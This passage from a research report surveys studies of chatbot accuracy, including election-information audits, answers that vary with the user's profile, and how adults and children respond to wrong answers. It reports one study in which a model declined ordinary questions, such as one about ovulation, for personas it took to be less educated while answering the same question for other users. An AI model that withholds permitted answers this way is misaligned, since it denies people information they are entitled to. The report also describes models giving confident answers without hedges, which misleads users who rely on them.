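The comparison between earlier and later answers is more relevant to ordinary users. When answers needed citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Fan and colleagues argue that this happens because the model receives the whole conversation as input each time, including its own mistakes. If a chatbot has wrongly written that doses of Halvorin should be four hours apart, it could use the same interval when answering a follow-up question about tomorrow's doses. In programming, error rates fell as the conversation went on, because the conversations usually narrowed from a broad request to one specific problem.

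### Questions that contain a mistake

Suppose the Halvorin leaflet forbids alcohol, and someone asks, "Since I can drink with Halvorin, how long after a beer should I take it?" The question contains a false premise, which the chatbot needs to correct first. Any answer that only gives a number of hours will be misleading.

Models handle some false premises well. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some of which they had invented and others that were real but little known. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item did not exist. The suggested explanation is that the training text contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure real one to make a guess worthwhile. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress the features that lead a model to decline.

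Models also tend to reject false claims that journalists have already investigated. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with leading questions based on false or misleading claims about US elections. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. The models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% and 2%. Most of the other answers took no clear position.

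The models did worse on claims that were vaguer or harder to disprove. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that models depend heavily on published fact-checks, and warn that the good results may not extend to new, local or little-known claims. If that is right, the false belief about Halvorin is harder for a model to refute than a famous conspiracy theory, because no journalist will have published a correction.

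Neither team asked the same question with and without its false premise, so their results don't show how much the premise lowers accuracy. Both teams also tested each false premise in a single question. A user who repeats a mistaken belief over several messages might get a different result.

### Voting information

Questions about how to vote are a good test of everyday reliability because many people need the answers, the rules differ from state to state, and officials publish the correct information. Besides the leading questions, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary ones for each of ten US states, such as whether someone can vote by mail. In mid-June 2026, they asked six models every question in English and Spanish, with web search on: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The models gave 2,400 answers in total, including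 those to the leading questions.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were unclear or left out something the voter needed, 6% were out of date, and 6% were wrong in some other way. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and the worst, Muse Spark, did so 61% of the time. Meta's system required a different method of data collection, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

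Many of the errors concerned rules that had recently changed, as the theory predicts. In Arizona, a voter whose signature doesn't match the one on file has a few days to fix the problem. For the 2026 elections, the limit was five calendar days after Election Day, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. Election Day was 3 November, so a voter relying on the old rule would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November.

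Every model made a similar error about Pennsylvania in at least one of the two languages, stating that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. The models could search the web, so in principle they could have found the correct rule. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had just changed, without warning the user.

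The wording of a question also affected how much a voter would learn. Utah asks voters to put four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check, compared with 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail. People who already know what to ask about therefore get better information.

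The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. All six models did worse in Spanish, though the drop was only 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini. Most of the difference came from missing details, but the share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. For the simple question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones.

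Part of the problem may be that models sometimes answer without searching. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. Among answers that cited sources, the number of sources mattered much less. The two most accurate models in English were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also asked each question only once per model and language, and a second attempt could have produced a different answer. The systems have also changed since June. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now draws on voting information across languages from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles it with state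 and local officials. The June results may therefore understate how well ChatGPT answered such questions just before the election.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that Forum AI published in May. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is three times the share of outdated and wrong answers in the ISD's English results, but the two teams used different questions and standards, so the difference is not evidence that chatbots improved between the tests.

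The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 answers AI systems gave to election questions in the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026. Fewer than half of the answers directed voters to their state's official election website, where they could have checked the information.

### Viral claims and health questions

People also ask chatbots whether a photo or video is real. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about the claims and images its staff were already investigating. Its 28 August article listed 39 major errors from five months of checks. The chatbots included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT.

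Grok, ChatGPT and both Gemini 2.5 models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II space mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. (People were sharing the footage with a false caption.) Doubting every picture would not protect users from this second kind of error.

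Full Fact repeated some of the questions after publishing articles on the claims. The Gemini 2.5 models still accepted the fake picture of Earth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still rejected the real footage of the fire. So a published correction does not guarantee a correct answer, even when it is specific and easy to find. Full Fact's list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it records mistakes without counting all the questions asked. It also covers only claims that were already circulating and hard to judge.

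Earlier tests of false news claims show why refusals should be counted as well as errors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and again in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. The share of refusals fell from 31% to zero once the chatbots had web search. All other responses correctly rejected the false claim, so their share must also have risen, from about 51% to 65%.

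Answers to health questions are harder to check, because two doctors may disagree about the best advice and a true statement can be dangerous for a particular patient. Agnoli and colleagues' September 2026 study of AI Overviews avoids part of this problem by checking answers against the cited sources, as does HalluHard for its medical questions. Neither therefore estimates how often chatbots give false advice to parents or patients.

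### Whether the answer depends on who asks

The Spanish results show that two people can ask the same question and get answers of different quality. Language is one reason, but a chatbot may also respond to what it has learned about the user.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models answer differently depending on who is asking. The study put a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those the model gave without a biography. One invented user, Alexei, came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in broken English. Another was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B each answered 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

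One experiment used pairs of biographies that listed the same hobbies and interests and differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the two larger models.

| Biography | Claude Opus, science | Claude Opus, misconceptions | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| US, more education | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 |
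| US, less education | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 |
| Iran, more education | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 |
| Iran, less education | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 |

Claude Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and much worse for the less educated Iranian. Being from Iran made little difference here if the user was well educated. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, but in another that used different biographies, its science score fell from about 96% to 94% for less educated users.

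Llama 3's scores changed erratically. Its science score fell from 88.7% to 67.4% for the well-educated American, while its misconceptions score rose for the less educated Iranian. Some of these changes may therefore have come from adding a biography, regardless of the traits it described.

On the misconceptions test, all three models were also significantly less accurate when the biography was in non-native English, even if it described a scientist with a doctorate. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users who had both little education and poor English.

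Some of the missing answers were refusals. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one case it refused to tell Alexei which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, although it answered correctly for other users. So models are sometimes able to answer a question but refuse because of who seems to be asking.

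Part of the effect may instead come from Claude playing the character in the biography and answering as that person would. Several of its replies imitated the user's speech, and in one it described itself as an "ol' boy" who was better at car repair than biology. Answering in character would still be a failure, but it differs from giving users worse information because they seem less educated, and a clearer prompt might prevent it.

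Poole-Dayan and colleagues published this work in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but the three models date from 2023 and 2024. The results show that such an effect can occur, but they don't establish that it occurs in current chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. However, the concern is more realistic for chatbots that remember past conversations, because they can add personal details to the model's input without the user retyping them.

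Newer projects study actual products. The States United Democracy Center tested Google's AI search in private browsing mode and with accounts that had a history of visiting election-skeptical websites, according to CyberScoop. At MIT, Adam Berinsky and others are studying whether different voters get different answers about elections. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

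### When the same advice is riskier for one person than another

A chatbot can also give everyone the same answer and still treat some people worse, if the answer is safe for most users and dangerous for a few. In an example from *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This is good advice for a healthy 27-year-old who runs, but it could harm an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

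The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of invented people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, illness and social support. A judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each person's profile.

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable person, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at about 5 or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for all three models and for both kinds of advice.

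Highly vulnerable people may get somewhat better answers if they describe their circumstances. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts from a person's profile to the question, such as their income or debts, the judge's score for this group rose from about 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point lower than the score the judge gave without seeing the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most important worked no better than choosing those that users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

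OpenAI's o3, a language model, judged the advice in this study, and the researchers did not check its ratings against those of human experts. It may have lowered a score partly because a profile full of problems made any advice look risky. The exact size of the drop is therefore not very reliable. The direction is more believable, since a doctor or financial adviser would also want to know about an eating disorder or heavy debts before judging the advice.

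This study is about harm, the third form of vulnerability described at the start of the report. The fitness advice contains no false statements, so it would score perfectly on an accuracy test, and making chatbots more accurate would not by itself protect the 17-year-old.

### Google's AI search on children's accounts

Invented biographies are a poor substitute for testing the settings that children use. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode. It made more than 2,600 queries from accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. Grabenstein (2026) described the results for PBS News in July, in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*.

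The features often gave different answers to the same query, presented invented information as fact and relied on poor sources, such as unchecked social media posts. Grabenstein's account gives no percentage for these errors, so they can't be compared with the voting results.

Most of the figures measure how the features responded to signs of danger. AI Overviews missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones. When a user on a child's account disclosed drug or alcohol use, AI Mode suggested a hotline or medical help 77% of the time and AI Overviews 63%. AI Mode recognized a question about a scraped hand as a possible sign of an eating disorder, while AI Overviews treated it as a skin problem. As in the fitness example, an answer about skin care could be accurate and still miss the possible eating disorder.

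Google replied that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people use its search engine. It also told PBS News that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses, but this is hard to assess because these systems can give a different answer each time. The objection to the queries gives some reason for caution in using the percentages to estimate how often children receive bad answers. It is a weaker defense of any particular answer, because a child could type an ambiguous statement about suicide.

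According to Common Sense Media, the features are the same for all users under 18, so an 11-year-old gets the same language and concepts as a 17-year-old. The later discussion of design covers whether separate products for children would do better.

### Does any test vary the user's age?

None of the tests above isolates the effect of age. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions without any personal information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied education, English proficiency and country. Kempermann and colleagues used profiles that differed in health, money and friends as well as age. Common Sense Media used accounts of two ages, but Grabenstein describes no matching queries from adult accounts, so an adult might have received the same poor answers.

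Testing whether chatbots answer people of different ages equally well would not be difficult. Researchers could ask how long to wait between doses of a real medicine, using accounts that are identical except for a stated age of 11, 40 or 80. They would need to ask many times from each account, because a single difference could be chance. They would also have to decide what counts as equal treatment, which a count of correct answers would not fully measure. A good answer might tell the 11-year-old to ask a parent, or ask the 80-year-old about kidney problems.

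Even that test would cover only the chatbot's answers, not how people respond to them. In two of its answers, Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Some voters would have known that the date was wrong, some would have checked it, and some might have gone to vote and found the polling place closed. Researchers who already had the correct date typed the questions, so the audit could not show how many voters would have believed the answer.

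## How adults respond to fluent wrong answers

Researchers measure how often people believe, check or ignore wrong answers by deliberately showing them to volunteers and recording what they do next. Nearly all of this research is on adults in general, and it provides the baseline for any claim about age. If most adults accept a wrong answer, a child or an eighty-year-old who accepts it is not unusually easy to mislead.

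### People stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong. In most of the experiments, they used recorded answers from the model, so a participant might read that the uniform was blue or bright yellow when it is white and red.

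In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as Google's summaries do, they were 35% and 1%.

People with AI answered more questions, but the extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Two of the 18 recorded AI answers contained something the researchers would have marked as correct, so a person who copied all 18 would have scored about 11%. Since people with AI got fewer questions right despite answering more, some of them must have dropped a correct answer or never searched their own memory for one. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without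 AI and 75.9 with it.

Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, a person should answer only when more than 50% confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right only 17% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

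The payments made people somewhat more careful. People consulted the AI for 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. In the two later experiments, which reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI also declined to answer more often, though in no more than 8% of cases. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to do so.

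The experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they would get one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered most of the six questions correctly at least some of the time. Participants may have reasonably assumed that an AI system would know more about films than they did. It is untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with a system that is usually right.

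### What makes a wrong answer convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an answer persuade people. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

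| Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. "Wait at least four hours between doses of Halvorin, because the active ingredient wears off by then" would probably persuade more people than "wait at least four hours", although the added reason is as false as the number. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. However, when Theta gave both an explanation and sources, as many chatbots now do, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

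People agreed with Theta's unexplained answers more often when the answers were wrong. The way Kim and colleagues chose the questions helps explain this. They kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural. The acceptance rates would probably be lower for easier questions.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

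Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was right and had no sources, 71.4% wanted to ask one if the answer had no explanation, but only 28.2% did if it had an explanation. The pattern was similar for wrong answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people reading them. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned.

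They found two gaps between the models' confidence in their answers and readers' confidence in them. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely each matched the models' real accuracy. Readers did worse, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only about 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers.

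Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and bare answers of about nine words. Readers were more confident in the longer versions but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wording also strongly affected readers' confidence. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered it, and "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. Participants who also had to answer the questions themselves did not become more accurate, because they had only their own knowledge and the chatbot's answer to go on. A person with a box of Halvorin would be better off, because doubt about "four hours" would give them a reason to read the leaflet. The models are old, but the results depend mostly on how people read, which is less likely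 to have changed.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot's confident tone affects how people see their own judgment as well as the chatbot. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed higher after the system was no longer involved. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, averaging about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Unlike Theta's explanations, those in that experiment had no effect on confidence, so the effect of an explanation may depend on what it contains. Training can make this worse because the reward models described earlier scored plain statements above hedged ones, favoring the tone that readers find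 more convincing.

### A friendly tone

A chatbot can also be persuasive because it is pleasant to talk to. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 adults they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in reply. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, and participants rated the more conversational version as more credible.

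Some of the claims were absurd. Liao's example, reported in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University account, is the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored because it responds to the user's exact question. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the chatbot's style, not how closely the answer fit the question.

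The reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. The journal article reports that a conversational style suppresses people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments. An earlier conference summary of the same experiment instead emphasized people's feeling that they were with a social being. Because the assistant gave only false information, the results don't show whether a friendly style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more likely to believe both.

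In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Some participants saw the chatbot's answers rewritten in a warm style, which kept the facts the same but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm version.

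This evidence is weaker than it seems. Participants did not give significantly fewer right answers with the warm chatbot, perhaps because those who rejected its choice often picked another wrong option. The two versions also differed less than intended, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm.

### Why people don't check

These wrong answers would have done less damage if people had checked them. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time when they clicked on a source and 24.2% of the time when they didn't. Even when they clicked, they were wrong in most cases, although the sources generally contained accurate information. The benefit of clicking may also be smaller than this difference, because people who choose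 to click may be more careful in other ways.

Yazan and colleagues put a web search button on every question page to make checking easy, and tracked which sites people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visited one. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check, which is a problem when the chatbot is wrong about something they haven't asked it before.

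Consulting other AI tools made people more accurate, but visiting more ordinary websites did not, possibly because Yazan and colleagues chose each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results. A person who searched could therefore find the same mistake again.

Liao and Sundar tested a verification tool that let users see whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. One group had no tool, one saw only a small warning icon, one could press a button to check, and one had to press it before continuing. Nearly half of the people who had the choice used the tool. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who pressed the button. People who chose to press it may already have been more suspicious, so the group that had to press it is a better test of the tool. McVerry does not give separate results for that group.

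Some people may avoid checking answers because they dislike the effort. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how easily people were persuaded with their scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. Of the traits the questionnaire covers, low enjoyment of effortful thinking was most clearly linked to being persuaded. Overall questionnaire scores were reliably linked to persuasion when the researchers combined three experiments, but in only one of the three on its own. Individual scores would therefore be a poor way to identify who needs protection.

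People can accept a wrong answer for different reasons. A review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), separates *skepticism* (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it) and reliance. One person might take Halvorin after four hours because they didn't doubt the answer. Another might have doubts but not bother to find the leaflet, and a third might check the leaflet and misread it. A warning could help the first person but would do little for the others. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance and few measure skepticism directly, so readers usually can't tell from the acceptance rates which of these failures occurred.

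### When the chatbot knows more than its user learns

People can also reach a wrong conclusion when the chatbot is capable of giving the right one. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

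The models did well when the researchers gave them the full description directly. Much of the information was then lost when people used them:

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

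Part of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

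The rest of the loss came after the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Some therefore relied too little on right answers, the opposite of what happened with the film questions. In both cases, people had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Reducing their trust in chatbots would not fix this, and might make them ignore more of the correct suggestions.

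The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But Bean and colleagues found that better test scores did not predict better results with people. When they had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as HalluHard, in which a model also plays the user.

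### The people and errors in these experiments

Several of the experiments included older adults. Participants were 18 to 79 years old (median 34) in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and 19 to 78 (average about 46) in the study by Yazan and colleagues. Bean and colleagues selected participants to resemble the UK adult population. But none of the published articles reports whether older participants accepted more wrong answers than younger ones.

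Yazan and colleagues come closest to testing whether older people are more easily misled by chatbots. They asked people how familiar they were with AI and chatbot terms. Older participants scored slightly lower, and people with lower scores gave fewer right answers when the chatbot was wrong. But age accounted for only about 4% of the variation in familiarity scores, and the researchers left age out of their analysis of who accepted wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that older people are more easily misled. Older participants may have had other advantages, such as more general knowledge, that made up for being less familiar with chatbots.

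An analysis by age would still leave out many of the people this report is about. Most of the teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* notes that Prolific users tend to be good with technology. An eighty-year-old who can install the browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Someone with early dementia, like the retired pharmacist's neighbor, would be unlikely to take part.

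The experiments also lasted a single session and contained far more errors than most people meet in ordinary use. Theta was wrong half the time, and the health assistant was always wrong. Over weeks of use, a person might learn which questions a chatbot gets wrong, or might check less and less because most answers turn out to be fine. But people also accept errors that researchers didn't plant. Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants kept that answer in nine of them.

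## How young children judge machines that make mistakes

The experiments on adults used written questions about films, geography or medicine, which a four-year-old could not answer. Researchers who study young children usually test whether a child will learn a new word from a person, a robot or a voice assistant. The researchers decide in advance what the speaker will say, so the results show how children respond to a machine's errors, but not how often a real machine would make them.

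### The selective-trust experiment

Stower, Kappas and Sommer ran a typical selective-trust experiment online with 111 children aged three to six, who watched videos of a person and a robot. It had three main steps, which Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, describes:

1. The person and the robot name objects that the child already knows. One might call a ball "a ball" while the other calls it "a shoe".
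2. An unfamiliar object appears, and the child chooses which of the two to ask for its name.
3. Both give a name for the object, and the child picks the name she thinks is right.

The child has never seen the new object, so she can't tell which name is right. Her choice depends on how accurate each speaker was earlier and on whether she generally prefers people or robots.

In another version, each child meets only one speaker, and the researchers measure whether the child accepts its new words. This is closer to using a chatbot, since a user usually has one answer to accept or doubt. It also avoids a weakness of the two-speaker version, in which a child who picks the accurate robot may trust it more than the other speaker but still not trust it much.

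### Errors by machines and errors by people

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) used the single-speaker version with 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched either a woman or a small humanoid robot name familiar objects, correctly or wrongly, and then name new ones. The woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*.

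Children accepted new words from the accurate robot about as readily as from the accurate woman. Children older than about four years and seven months distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman to a similar degree, while younger children trusted the robot less than the woman.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, studied 180 Chinese preschoolers whose average age was just over four. Each child met an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children decided whether to trust the voice assistant or robot based on its past accuracy, but generally kept trusting the person even after errors.

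Li suggests that younger children may pay more attention to who is speaking, and older children to what the speaker knows. Experience could also explain the difference. A three-year-old has heard adults name thousands of things correctly, so a few odd labels may hardly change her opinion of them. If she has never encountered a robot, the same few labels are all the evidence she has about it. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, and children who now talk to machines every day might be more forgiving of their mistakes.

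A child may stop believing a robot and still want to play with it. In the experiment by Stower and colleagues, children generally followed whichever speaker had been accurate, but when both had been, they chose the robot more often. They also tended to say that an inaccurate person was doing things on purpose, but not an inaccurate robot. Some of the children's enthusiasm for the robot may have come from its novelty, and it was weaker among the older children.

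Three-year-olds seem to find it hard to choose a machine over a person even when the machine is better. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarizes research in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent person, while three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar for a humanoid robot and one shaped like a truck. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports much the same age difference when the information was nonverbal.

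In research by Anna-Lisa Vollmer at Bielefeld University in Germany, children gave in to "peer pressure" from robots even when the robot was clearly wrong, according to the radio station 2SER's summary, *Children have more faith in robot's intelligence than their own*. The summary gives no figures. The result is compatible with the word-learning experiments, despite the apparent conflict, because a child may repeat an answer to avoid disagreeing, without believing it.

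### When a reliable partner becomes unreliable

Researchers have to give children and adults the same task to learn whether children are easier to mislead. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) did this with 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*.

Participants played a guessing game with a partner on video, either a woman or a humanoid robot. In each round they saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names, such as "blap", "lorp" and "tunk". The partner picked one, then the participant chose, and a bell or buzzer signaled whether the choice was right. The partner was right in rounds 1 to 4 and wrong in rounds 5 to 8. After each wrong answer, the partner admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologized, or said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

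The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the partner's word. Random guessing would give 33%. From round 6 on, the ranges cover all six combinations of partner and reaction.

| Round | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before any feedback | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6, after one error | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7, after two errors | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8, after three errors | 11–25% | 32–46% |

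From the start, children followed the partner less often than adults did. Six- and seven-year-olds also lost more trust than adults after the errors began. The share of rounds in which they followed the partner fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for adults. The drop among four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from that of either group. Whether the partner was a robot or a person made no overall difference for the children.

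Children and adults differed most strikingly when the partner gloated. After the woman made two deliberate errors, 7% of children still chose her word, compared with 54% of adults, even though the adults recognized that a partner who behaved this way meant harm.

Six- and seven-year-olds were more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologized than a woman who apologized. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that these children expected a person to apologize out of politeness but took the robot's apology as sincere. If children respond to chatbots the same way, they could be misled, because a language model can produce an apology as easily as any other sentence, and the apology is no evidence that its next answer will be right.

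These results don't prove that children are better judges than adults. Abandoning the partner was right in this game because the partner never gave another correct answer. With a source that is usually right, giving up after two errors would mean relying on it too little. Adults may have expected the partner to recover, as people and machines often do. They also played alone online, while an experimenter talked each child through the game, so some adults may have paid less attention. Almost all the children came from families with a college-educated parent, and the comparison between age groups was exploratory. Still, the experiment doesn't support the assumption that young children are more gullible than adults when they can see that a machine has made a mistake.

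### Children who have seen false claims check more

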